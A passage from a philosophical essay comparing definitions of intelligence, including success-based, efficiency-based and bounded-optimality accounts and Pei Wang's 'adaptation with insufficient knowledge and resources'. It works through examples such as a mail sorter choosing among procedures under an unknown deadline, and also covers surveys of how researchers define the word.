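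When Richens and colleagues call such agents "bounded", they mean that the agent's shortfall from the best possible policy is limited, not that its resources are. The best possible policy may be one that the agent could never work out. Suppose a robot has three minutes to leave a maze, and a perfect planner would always get out. If the robot's slow processor finds the route in time in only 40% of mazes, δ has to be at least 0.6, even if no other program on that processor could do better. The definition makes allowance for bad odds but not for limited thinking. Team 1 does well under this definition because comparing 30% with 10% takes hardly any thought.

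*A Theory of Intelligences* (Hochberg, 2024) takes more account of the agent's own limits. It defines a goal's difficulty as its complexity relative to ability, either the individual system's or a benchmark's. We could therefore judge the robot against its own ability or against the perfect planner's, and we would reach different verdicts.

Richens and colleagues wanted their definition in order to prove something about what competent agents must know. They show that an agent's choices reveal how its environment works. One can repeatedly offer the agent a choice between two goals and observe which it pursues, because a competent agent tends to pursue the likelier one. If an action leads to some result with probability p, these choices reveal p with an error of at most

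√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an even chance and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 24 percentage points for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and about 7 points at depth 101. So even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals, though an agent that looks only one step ahead need not have learned any of this.

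The proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. This rules out environments with traps, such as a search in which the hiker may die. One can still divide a team's chance of success in such a search by the best possible chance, but the theorem no longer applies.

### Success per unit of resource

Efficiency accounts divide success by the resources used to achieve it. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization. Optimization means steering events towards outcomes the agent prefers, and "cross-domain" means the agent can do this in many fields. We measure optimization power by the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit. Yudkowsky suggests dividing this power by the resources used.

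Suppose two programs plan delivery routes. The first works for ten hours and finds a plan in the best millionth of all possible plans, which scores about 20 bits. The second works for one hour and finds a plan in the best thousandth, which scores about 10 bits. The first program has more raw success, but the second is more efficient, at about 10 bits an hour against 2.

One reader of Yudkowsky's proposal objected with a similar comparison, between a supercomputer that thinks like a third grader and a phone that thinks like a second grader on a thousandth of the resources. The reader argued that we would still call the supercomputer more intelligent, because the word refers to power, not efficiency. The economist Robin Hanson objected to the division itself, and proposed describing how a system's output changes as each of its inputs changes. This would be more informative about the two route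 planners. With ten hours, the second program might find a far better plan than the first, or it might find nothing new after the first hour, and we can't tell which from its hourly rate.

Dividing success by resources can also raise the score of an agent that gives up early. Team 1 has a 30% chance of success in three hours, or 10 percentage points an hour. Suppose another team spends six minutes searching the most likely corner of valley A, which gives it a 2% chance, and then goes home. It scores 20 points an hour, twice Team 1's score. On a resource-bounded account, this team did badly because it left nearly all of its available time unused. Such an account compares what an agent did with what else it could have done with its resources, which an efficiency account does not.

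Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, divides by information instead of time. François Chollet is an AI researcher who wanted to separate intelligence from skill, because a developer can give a program almost any skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. The definition measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each task contributes roughly

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

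to the score. Priors are the share of a good solution's information that the system has from the start. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one has both the system's starting state and the shortest program that did perfectly in training. The final score is an average over many tasks, with more weight for those considered more valuable.

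Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits the training examples may therefore not be enough, and a learner has to prepare for cases that differ from them.

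Chollet writes that "High skill is not high intelligence". Suppose two systems learn a new board game whose generalization difficulty is 0.3 for both. The first starts with priors of 0.6, gains experience of 0.4 and reaches a skill of 0.9. The second starts with priors of 0.1, gains experience of 0.2 and reaches a skill of 0.6. The first plays better, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.3 ÷ 1.0 = 0.27, while the second scores 0.6 × 0.3 ÷ 0.3 = 0.6.

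This explains the case of Peter and the triangle. His lesson in Pythagoras' theorem counts as experience, so his faster answers afterwards do not show that he became more intelligent. When he drew the triangle, he got a good result with very little relevant knowledge.

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises Chollet's definition as the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. "Speed" is a little misleading, because Chollet's formula doesn't measure time. He mentions using time, computing power and energy efficiently, and avoiding risk, only as possible additions. A system that needs a year of computing to learn from three examples can therefore outscore one that needs a minute to learn from six.

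Like universal intelligence, the formula depends on the lengths of programs, which depend on the choice of programming language. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, shows that this choice matters even more for a ratio. Suppose that a task's generalization difficulty, which ranges from 0 to 1, is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to every length, the same task's difficulty becomes 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, or nearly 1.

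One reply is to fix a language with as little built-in information as possible. But Gurevich adds that no program can calculate the required lengths, or even approximate them to within a fixed error. He regards the mathematics as an inspiration for Chollet's approach rather than its foundation, though he still finds it hard to deny that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant, whom Gurevich consulted, doubts that any model fits the everyday idea of intelligence well, and asks what real phenomenon Chollet's model describes. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful for research, not that it is the one true definition.

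In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025) propose a measure of intelligence for all living things, including those without brains. They treat intelligence as efficient search, and divide the work a random walk would take to reach the goal by the work the organism does. The score is the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, so an organism that saves 99.9% of the work scores 3, and one that does no better than a random walk scores 0.

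Suppose a random walk to some food takes 20,000 units of energy on average. One animal always finds the food but uses 10,000 units each time. Another gives up quickly and finds the food on half its trips, but each trip takes 50 units, so it uses 100 units per success. The first animal has the higher success rate, but its search efficiency is 0.3, compared with 2.3 for the second.

This measure compares an agent with blind search, whereas Richens and colleagues compare it with the best possible policy. In the rescue case, a team that picks a valley at random finds, on average, one hiker per 15 hours of searching, and a team that always picks A finds one per 10. Team 1's method therefore scores log₁₀(15/10), or about 0.18. The score is positive even though the method usually fails. It is low because there are only two valleys, so even the best choice is not much better than a guess.

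## Bounded optimality: the best program a given machine can run

Universal intelligence leaves out an agent's computing power, and efficiency accounts divide success by the resources used. Bounded optimality instead fixes the machine and compares the agent with the best that machine could do. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz introduced the idea in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987). Russell and Subramanian made it precise enough to prove theorems about in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), after rejecting three other standards of rationality.

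### Why the other three standards fail

A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has perceived so far. This standard allows for ignorance, and Team 1 met it in the rescue case even though the hiker was in the other valley. But it makes no allowance for the time it takes to compute a choice, and the moment to act may pass before a real agent finishes. Russell and Subramanian conclude that no perfectly rational agent exists in any nontrivial environment.

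Calculative rationality drops the demand for speed. A calculatively rational agent eventually arrives at the choice that would have been best when it started thinking. Much of AI research had worked to this standard, in the hope of speeding the programs up later. Programs can meet it, but the answer often comes too late to be useful. A chess program that follows every line of play to the end will find the right move, but Russell and Subramanian note that it may take 10^50 times too long. An essay published by Edge gives an everyday example: it isn't very useful to work out that you should pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car if this takes more than a few seconds. Team 3, which was still comparing maps when its three hours ran out, may well have been calculatively rational.

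Metalevel rationality means maximizing expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs", as the statistician I. J. Good defined it in 1971. He called it Type II rationality to distinguish it from perfect rationality. For each decision, the agent has to find the best combination of what to think about and what to do.

Horvitz separates the benefit of the information that a computation provides from the harm done by computing it, such as delay. Suppose each minute of delay lowers a patient's chance of recovery by one percentage point. A full analysis of the case would give a 90% chance if it were instant, but it takes 30 minutes, which leaves 60%. A rule of thumb would give 80%, but it takes only two minutes, which leaves 78%. Horvitz observes that limits like these can "convert the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics".

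Someone has to do this calculation, however, and it can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian interpret Good's Type II chess player as one that examines whichever lines of play lead it to the best move within the time limit. If there are 30 legal moves and time to examine five, there are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and comparing them all would take far longer than examining all 30 moves. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three central problems in metareasoning (reasoning about what to think about) are computationally hard. Most systems that control their own reasoning have to deal with at least one of them.

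Setting aside a fixed part of the agent's time for metareasoning leads back to the regress that Icard avoids by leaving the calculation to an outside observer. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) calls the choice of how much time to set aside a meta-metareasoning problem, and adds that each further level of reasoning takes more computation than the one below. The paper resorts to approximations. According to *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021), the computer scientist Shlomo Zilberstein takes the agent's way of solving problems as given and looks only for the best way to control it. If a designer works out the control policy in advance, the agent can follow it with little computation. But even perfect control does not improve poor problem-solving methods.

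Optimizing one decision at a time also leaves out the value of work that an agent can reuse. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes a similar criticism of AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible universal intelligence score, because AIXI's definition leaves out the computation an agent saves by keeping a result and reusing it. Suppose a delivery robot could spend ten minutes building a map that would save it two minutes on each trip. If it considers only today's trip, it will never build the map, but over 50 trips the map would save a net 90 minutes. In *Bounded optimality*, Horvitz describes the goal as the best expected performance over a sequence of challenges, such as an agent's lifetime.

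### Definition 6

Russell and Subramanian therefore optimize the agent's whole program. Their definition needs five terms:

- A machine, M, runs a program one time step at a time. In each step it carries out a limited number of instructions and outputs an action, which may be to do nothing because the program is still thinking.
- A program, l, is anything that M can run. It receives what the agent perceives and can store information from one step to the next.
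- An agent function assigns an action to every possible history of perceptions. It describes what an agent does at each moment and leaves out how.
- An agent function is feasible for M if some program produces it when M runs that program.
- The value of a program, V(l, M, E), is the average utility of what happens when M runs it, taken over a set of environments E and weighted by how likely each one is.

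A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output, but it is feasible on a given machine only if a program running on that machine gives the output on time. Perfect chess is computable because the game is finite, but no personal computer can play it under tournament rules.

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest value of all, feasible or not. Definition 6 restricts the comparison to programs that the machine can run. A bounded-optimal agent on machine M, for environments E, runs the program

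l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), taken over every program l in L_M

where L_M is the set of all programs that M can run, and "argmax" means whichever of them gives the highest value.

Some program always meets this standard, because only finitely many programs fit on a finite machine and at least one of them must do best. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so it can hold any one of 2^67,000,000 different programs. Very few of these play legal chess, and at least one has the best average result against a given group of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian do not identify which one.

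### Three procedures and an unknown deadline

They start with a much simpler machine, which sorts mail. It scans the zip code on each letter and has to choose a bin before the next letter arrives. It has several procedures for reading zip codes. Each has a run time and a quality, which is the average reward the machine earns if it acts on that procedure's answer. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, the machine uses the answer from the highest-quality procedure that has finished.

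Suppose there are three procedures:

- Fast takes 2 seconds and has a quality of 0.2.
- Medium takes 5 seconds and has a quality of 0.5.
- Slow takes 7 seconds and has a quality of 0.7.

Theorem 1 covers a deadline that the designer knows in advance. The best program is then the single best procedure that finishes in time, which is Medium if the deadline is six seconds. Theorem 2 covers the case in which there is no deadline but each second of run time reduces the result's value by a fixed amount. The best program is then the single procedure with the highest quality after that reduction. If the reduction is 0.05 a second, Fast is worth 0.10, Medium 0.25 and Slow 0.35, so the machine should run Slow.

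If the designer doesn't know the deadline, a sequence can be useful. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs Fast and then Medium, there are three possibilities:

- In the first 2 seconds (20% of runs), it has no answer and earns nothing.
- Between 2 and 7 seconds (50%), it uses Fast's answer, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.
- After 7 seconds (30%), it uses Medium's answer, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

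The program is therefore worth 0.25. The other programs worth considering compare as follows.

| Program | Runs with no answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 20% | 0.16 |
| Medium only | 50% | 0.25 |
| Slow only | 70% | 0.21 |
| Fast, then Medium | 20% | 0.25 |
| Fast, then Slow | 20% | 0.21 |

Slow gives the best answers but finishes in time in only 30% of runs. Running Medium alone ties with running Fast and then Medium, but it leaves the machine without an answer much more often. The tie depends on the exact numbers. If Fast took one second instead of two, running it before Medium would be worth 0.30, more than any procedure run alone.

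Russell and Subramanian also simulated a letter sorter with 40 neural networks to choose from, whose accuracy rose with run time. At the best setting, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single one on the same hardware. It also coped better with letters that arrived at irregular intervals.

If quality is the chance of choosing the right bin, the best program in the three-procedure example sorts only a quarter of the letters correctly, and in one run out of five it gives no answer. It would fail any test that required a 50% success rate, but so would every other program the machine could build from these procedures.

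Finding the best program is easy here because there are so few. Russell and Subramanian give algorithms that find the best sequence of procedures for more complicated patterns of deadlines. They also show that a system that has to learn the procedures itself can get close to the best program. For instance, if each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best possible one and each estimate of quality is within 0.01 of the true value, the resulting program falls short of the best by at most 0.04.

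Icard reports arguments that, for harder tasks, finding the best program is often as difficult as solving the task itself, and that the same would be true for evolution as well as for individual learners. So although a bounded-optimal program always exists, real people and machines may seldom run one.

### Ranking programs by success

Definition 6 combines the resource-bounded and success-based accounts. The best program is the one with the highest average success among those the machine can run. If reaching the goal scores 1 and missing it scores 0, a program's value is its success rate.

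A program gets no extra credit for effort or good reasons. Russell and Subramanian say that what matters first is what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". Even a lookup table like Block's could be the best program for a machine with enough memory to hold it, so their standard does not address Block's worries about thought. In the talk that defines intelligence as bounded optimality, Russell also calls intelligence "the ability to act successfully". The two descriptions are compatible if success means average success and a program is compared only with other programs for the same machine.

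For a robot in the rescue case, a program that always picks the more likely valley is better than one that picks at random, because it finds more hikers. If no other program the robot can run finds more, the first program is also bounded-optimal, even if a particular search finds no one.

### Can anyone judge a single act?

Russell also concludes that the notion of rational action "does not make sense for bounded systems". He thinks the question of what to do when you can't calculate what to do has no answer. You can only ask which program would do best on average across the decisions you will face.

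Chess shows why, as the bet on a digit of π does. Even if finding a winning move would take a week, any chess computer could run a short program that plays it instantly in that one position. The time limit matters only when the same program has to handle many positions, because no machine can store the answers to all of them.

This argument is weaker when the agent lacks information rather than computing power. Comparing 30% with 10% takes almost no thought, so Team 1 could easily find the act with the highest expected utility on its evidence. We can judge that act directly, much as Russell himself did when he and Norvig judged that the man killed on the Champs Elysées had been rational to cross the street.

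Some computer scientists want to judge individual decisions even when thinking time is short. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) suggests that the quality of an agent's decision may depend on the information, time and resources it had at the time. We could make this precise by calling an act intelligent if the machine's best program would have produced it.

Ties are a problem for this proposal. In the mail example, Medium alone and Fast followed by Medium are equally good programs, but if the deadline comes after four seconds, only one of them has an answer. So we can't say what "the best program" would have done.

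A more serious problem is that the best program may make obvious mistakes. Suppose a sorter has to read ten styles of handwriting but has memory for only nine. If it earns the same reward for every letter it sorts correctly, its best program leaves out the rarest style and sends all letters in that style to the wrong bin. No program would do better on that machine, but I would still call each missorted letter a mistake. It would be odd to call those acts intelligent just because preventing them would have caused more mistakes elsewhere. Bounded optimality can therefore justify an agent's program without showing that every act it produces is good.

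### The machine that can run only one program

A machine that can run only one program is always bounded-optimal, because it can't run a better one. Suppose a rescue robot is wired so that it can only drive to valley B. It finds the hiker in 10 cases out of 100 but still meets Definition 6.

Whether a behaviour counts as bounded-optimal also depends on where we draw the line between machine and program. Suppose a laptop plays chess by always making the first legal move in alphabetical order. Its program is far from optimal, because the laptop could run a much better one. If an engineer builds the same program into a chip that can run nothing else, the chip makes the same moves at the same speed, but it is bounded-optimal. For people the line is even less clear. A chess player's bad habits might be part of the machine or a program that a good teacher could replace.

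The choice of goal creates a similar problem. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that for any policy, one can construct an objective that makes it optimal. The robot, for example, does extremely well if its goal is to visit valley B. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem by treating the measure of success as external to the agent. The designer sets it, so nobody can adjust it afterwards to fit what the agent did.

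They have no equally firm rule about what counts as a machine. They suggest treating AI as the study of bounded optimality, especially for complex tasks and "reasonably powerful computing devices". This would exclude the robot, but only by adding a requirement that the machine be fairly capable, which is not in Definition 6.

We could also ask how many of the programs a machine can run do as well as the one it is running. The robot has only one program, so running the best one is no achievement. With three procedures, there are 15 sequences that use each procedure at most once, and seven of them tie for the best value, so a random choice would succeed almost half the time. Only a tiny fraction of the programs that fit on an eight-megabyte computer play chess well.

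This distinguishes the robot from the chess computer, but it measures how hard the program was to find, and the designer may deserve the credit for finding it. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* argues that rationality is best understood as a property of the relationship between an agent and a designer. On that view, the robot's programmer made the best possible use of a terrible machine, and whoever chose the machine made a bad decision. That is a sensible way to assess engineers, but it gives us no reason to call the robot intelligent.

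### Comparing agents on different machines

Definition 6 also doesn't tell us how to rank agents that run on different machines. Suppose a second mail sorter is twice as fast, so Fast takes 1 second, Medium 2.5 and Slow 3.5. Its best program is worth 0.455, which it can achieve by running Slow alone. But its owner has installed a program that runs only Medium and is worth 0.375.

This faster sorter isn't bounded-optimal, while the original sorter is if it runs its best program. Yet the faster one puts 37.5 letters out of 100 in the right bin, and the original only 25. The faster sorter does better when we compare these values directly, but measured against the best its own machine could do, the original scores 100% and the faster one 82%. Someone buying a sorter should use the first comparison, and someone deciding which programmer to hire should probably use the second.

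Richens and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing all agents with the same ideal, the best possible policy. If a perfect sorter would get every letter right, the original machine falls short by 75% and the faster one by 62.5%. We can rank them this way only because the ideal doesn't depend on either machine's limits.

Russell and Subramanian offer a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which makes less depend on the exact machine. They borrow the idea from the study of algorithms, where researchers usually ignore constant factors in speed because small improvements in hardware or coding can change them. In its simplest version, a program l meets the standard on machine M if there is some number k such that

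V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run

where kM is the same machine made k times faster or given k times as much memory. In other words, the program would do at least as well as any competitor if it had a better machine and the competitor did not. Another version requires this of the worst results in all sufficiently complex environments, instead of the average. Neither version sets a maximum for k, but Russell and Subramanian would not be satisfied with a program that needed an enormous one.

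With the original three procedures and the unknown deadline, running Slow alone is worth 0.21, so it isn't bounded-optimal. It does meet the looser standard, because on a machine about 9% faster it would be worth just over 0.25, enough to match the original machine's best program. Running Fast alone doesn't meet it, because its quality is only 0.2 and no increase in speed can raise its value to 0.25.

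This standard lets a designer write a program without knowing what kind of deadline it will face. Russell and Subramanian build one by running the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in that order. In the example, this means doing nothing, running Fast twice and then running Slow. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program is never behind the original machine's best program. It is worth about 0.55, only slightly less than the 0.58 or so that a designer who knew how the deadlines were distributed could get from the faster machine.

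Asymptotic optimality removes the dependence on small details of hardware, so a programmer can recognise a good design without starting again whenever the computer gets a little faster. Russell and Subramanian expect such designs to stay good over a fairly wide range of machines, except those so small that a slight change in speed alters the best design and those powerful enough to compute the perfect decision.

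The triviality objection still applies. If a machine has only one program, that program meets the looser standard with k = 1 because there are no others to compare it with. The standard also doesn't rank the two mail sorters, because it depends on whether a program would do well enough with more resources, not on how well the agents perform as they are.

Asymptotic bounded optimality also weakens the connection with success. Suppose the deadline is always six seconds. Slow takes seven, so on the original machine it never finishes and every letter goes unsorted, while Medium would sort half of them correctly. On a machine 17% faster, Slow would finish in time and sort 70% correctly, so it is asymptotically bounded-optimal. A program can therefore meet this standard and fail every time on its own machine, even when another program would succeed half the time there.

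## How researchers define the word: surveys and a published dispute

A few theorists proposed universal intelligence and bounded optimality. One can find out what researchers in general mean by "intelligence" by reading their definitions or asking them.

### What the collected definitions mention

Legg and Hutter (2007) reproduce 71 informal definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. They find that the definitions repeatedly describe intelligence as belonging to an individual agent dealing with its surroundings, related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and dependent on how well the agent adapts to different goals and surroundings. They used these three features to write the one-sentence definition behind their universal intelligence formula.

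Counted strictly, the definitions support the second feature less than one might expect. The third column below shows how many definitions name a goal, an end, an objective or success, and the last column shows how many name limited resources.

| Source of the definitions | Number | Name a goal or success | Name limited resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups | 18 | 0 | 0 |
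| Psychologists | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| AI researchers | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 71 | 16 | 4 |

Another nine definitions mention solving or dealing with problems, which is close to succeeding at a goal, so a looser count gives 25. Even by that count, most of the definitions refer to learning, reasoning, understanding or adapting without specifying what these abilities have to achieve. Goals appear mainly in the 18 definitions from AI researchers, one of which is Legg and Hutter's own.

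Few of the 16 say what kind of success they mean. Two AI researchers, James Albus and Ricardo Gudwin, refer to the probability of success. By their definitions, Team 1 in the rescue case acted intelligently when it searched the more likely valley.

The four definitions that mention limited resources come from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, Ray Kurzweil, David Poole and his co-authors, and Pei Wang. Kurzweil's is the closest to a resource-bounded account because it defines intelligence as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals. Wang's is the only one of the four that doesn't mention goals.

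The zeros in the last column are only weak evidence that psychologists consider limits irrelevant. Wang (2019) points out in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that psychologists use the concept mainly to compare people with one another. Everybody has limited time and knowledge, so a definition written for that purpose can assume those limits without stating them.

### Asking researchers directly

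Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025). They asked which of ten criteria were relevant to the researchers' use of the word "intelligence". The respondents came from fields such as language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science, and most worked in universities.

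| Criterion | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% |
| Adaptability | 83% |
| Reasoning | 83% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% |
| Problem solving | 74% |
| Planning | 70% |
| Perception | 63% |
| Goal achievement | 55% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% |
| Embodiment | 23% |

Goal achievement came eighth, but its wording may have put some respondents off. The survey defined it as accomplishing defined objectives "and optimizing for specific tasks", and a researcher who thinks of intelligence as general might well reject the second half. The most popular criterion, generalization, meant "successfully handling new types of data and situations". Many respondents therefore chose success with unfamiliar problems without choosing goal achievement.

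None of the ten criteria concerned limited time or computing power, so the percentages don't measure how many researchers would have chosen such a criterion. Adaptability, defined as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks, is the closest to one, because an agent facing a novel task lacks some of the knowledge it needs.

Højer and colleagues found few significant differences between fields, occupations or career stages, which suggests that the ranking doesn't just reflect who replied. But they recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the sample consists of people who wanted to answer. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many left after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that even researchers interested enough to volunteer find it hard to specify what they mean by "intelligence".

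Other attempts have the same weakness or a worse one. According to Wang, Monett and Lewis (2018) identified hundreds of definitions in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*. In his call for participants, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, Colin Lewis asked readers to forward it to anyone who might be interested, and offered to consider respondents' own definitions for the resulting paper. Recruiting this way can collect a wide variety of views, but the share of respondents who like a given definition is weak evidence of what researchers as a whole think. Samuel (2026), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence!*, describes a project with more than 100 contributors and notes that common definitions are still lacking.

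Even a better sample wouldn't show how respondents would apply the criteria they tick, which is the main difficulty. Someone who ticks "goal achievement" may mean reaching the goal today, reaching it in most cases, or reaching it as often as anyone could. To distinguish these meanings, a survey would have to describe an agent that chooses well but fails, and ask whether it is intelligent.

Wang would also deny that any survey could settle what a research field should mean by its central term, because surveys can supply only a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word. He distinguishes this from a working definition, which states how a researcher intends to use the word.

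### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang judges working definitions by four requirements he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A good definition is similar to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple. The requirements can conflict, and researchers weigh them differently.

His own working definition, which dates from 1995, is that intelligence means "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is sufficient if the system already knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and resources are sufficient if it can afford to run that procedure. Wang spells out the insufficiency as three requirements:

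- **Finite capacity.** The system's speed and memory stay roughly constant, and it has to manage them instead of merely using them up.
- **Real-time operation.** New tasks can arrive at any moment, and each has a deadline or at least some urgency, so a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late.
- **Openness.** Nobody restricts what the system may hear or have to do. It must respond reasonably even to tasks beyond its present skills and to evidence against its present beliefs.

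The mail sorter from the previous section meets the first requirement and part of the second, but not the third. It has a fixed list of procedures and receives only letters. The sorter illustrates why Wang considers "insufficient" a stricter condition than "bounded", since a system with bounded resources could cope by accepting only the tasks it can already do. He also objects that Russell's bounded optimality selects a program from a given set, whereas an intelligent system has to build a new method for each problem from the parts it has.

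Wang argues that a system can solve a problem even though it started with too little knowledge and too few resources, because the shortage exists before the system has found out what will suffice. He adds that the assumption of a shortage describes the system's situation as a whole, so an intelligent system may still have some easy tasks.

In Wang's definition, "adaptation" refers to "the attempt, not the consequence". An adaptive system uses its past experience to predict the future, and its adjustments help only if the future resembles the past. If it doesn't, they may make matters worse, but they still count as adaptive because they are judged by the experience the system had when it made them.

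Suppose a rescue service finds most of its missing hikers in valley A for twenty years and gradually moves its searchers there. Then an unnoticed landslide diverts hikers into valley B. For the next few months, a service that had always divided its searchers equally between the two valleys would find more hikers. Even so, only the first service behaved intelligently under Wang's definition.

Success can also come without intelligence. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", as in animal instinct or an ordinary computer program. In stable surroundings instinct is often simpler and more efficient, while in complete chaos neither instinct nor intelligence works. Intelligence has the advantage only where things change, but not too fast. He therefore accepts that anyone who already has an efficient program for a job should use it instead of NARS, the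 reasoning system he designed to fit the definition.

### "Superfluous, or wrong"

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter discuss the four definitions that mention limited resources and consider the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, as it seems to be, a definition need not mention it. If the limit is avoidable, for example through a vastly more powerful kind of computation, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also say we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the human.

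They say a key goal of AI research is to get the most intelligence from a given amount of computation, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence itself. Their formula does give a higher score for one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns quickly from little data collects more reward.

I think the claim that the measure needn't mention limits is half right. A computer with too little memory to find good moves will make bad ones, so its score will fall even if the formula doesn't mention memory. Time is different, because the formula ignores how long an agent thinks. Every real agent has limited time, and adding that limit would change the scores.

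The argument about powerful machines threatens Wang's definition less than it seems to, because by "insufficient" he means insufficient for the tasks at hand. A computer a billion times faster than today's would still run short of resources if people gave it harder problems, so it could still count as intelligent. His definition excludes only machines with enough resources for any task people might give them, such as AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible universal intelligence.

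The rat example is mainly an objection to efficiency accounts, which would rank the rat above a human for doing the same with fewer resources. Wang doesn't divide success by resources, although he says that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently. The example is also a problem for anyone who would rank agents by how close they come to their own best, since the rat might be using its small brain perfectly while the human wastes half of a large one.

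Wang replies to Legg and Hutter that, as far as he knows, every test of intelligence has an explicit or implicit time limit. He adds that people don't usually consider it intelligent to examine every possibility and pick the best, which is basically what AIXI does. Such time limits show that speed matters when we judge intelligence. They give less support to the idea that only the attempt counts, because a timed test gives marks for right answers and none for a sensible approach that ran out of time.

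### Should success count for more?

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's article. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree with Wang that completing tasks is not enough for intelligence, since nematode worms thrive on simple strategies in stable surroundings. But they think his definition leaves out two kinds of intelligent system.

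Crosby and Shevlin describe a Resilient Expert, which has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it never runs short. Bees come close to this when they navigate, using landmarks, the sun's position and, under cloud, the polarization of light, while also tracking their own speed and direction. They also describe a Fragile Genius, such as a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably obtain food, clothes or even music paper. They think most of us are fragile in this way, because without our technology and inherited knowledge we would struggle to find food or build a shelter.

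The composer seems to me the weaker example. Nobody has a procedure for writing a great symphony, so the composer is already working with insufficient knowledge, if only in music. The bee is also open to dispute, because Wang counts only adaptation within a single lifetime, so whatever part of the bee's skill is inborn would be instinct. Crosby and Shevlin's imagined expert, whose knowledge and resources are ample in every field, is a better example. Wang's definition implies that this expert is not intelligent, which few people would accept.

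Crosby and Shevlin conclude that the definition should give more prominence to the difficulty of a system's tasks and its ability to solve them, while keeping insufficiency as the unifying theme. Both of their examples are systems that succeed. The examples support calling a system intelligent when it succeeds without a shortage, but they give no reason to deny intelligence to an agent that does its best under a shortage and fails.

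Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, starts from a definition based entirely on success. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes money and muscles, which also help people achieve goals, so the definition avoids the billion-dollar objection.

Sutton adds an account of what it means to have a goal, treating a system as goal-achieving if it is more useful to understand it through its outcomes than through its mechanism. This depends partly on the observer. Someone who uses a thermostat may find it helpful to think of it as trying to keep the room warm, whereas someone repairing it needs to know how the parts work. Team 1 still had a goal even though its search failed, because "they were looking for the hiker" is still the best explanation of what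 it did. A system that hardly ever got near its supposed goal would be different, because the goal would no longer help anyone predict the outcome.

In *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, Thórisson (2020) calls Wang's definition the most important one so far. He also edited the commentaries, with Monett and Lewis. He worries that "adaptation" covers too much, since species adapt by evolution and even sand adapts to the shape of a bucket. He would add the requirement that someone, either the agent or another party, can constrain the adaptation at will. Evolution doesn't meet this requirement, because no one can instruct it to do the dishes before noon or without breaking any. The change brings goals back into the definition as limits on which results are acceptable, although the agent still doesn't have to achieve them every time.

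### The concept and the research programme

Some of these disagreements would disappear if each side chose a different word. Wang requires a definition to be fruitful, which concerns what it will lead people to build, and researchers with different plans can reasonably disagree about that. He says that Legg and Hutter's definition is not wrong but aims at a different problem from his, and that "AI" is a shared name for several research fields with different goals.

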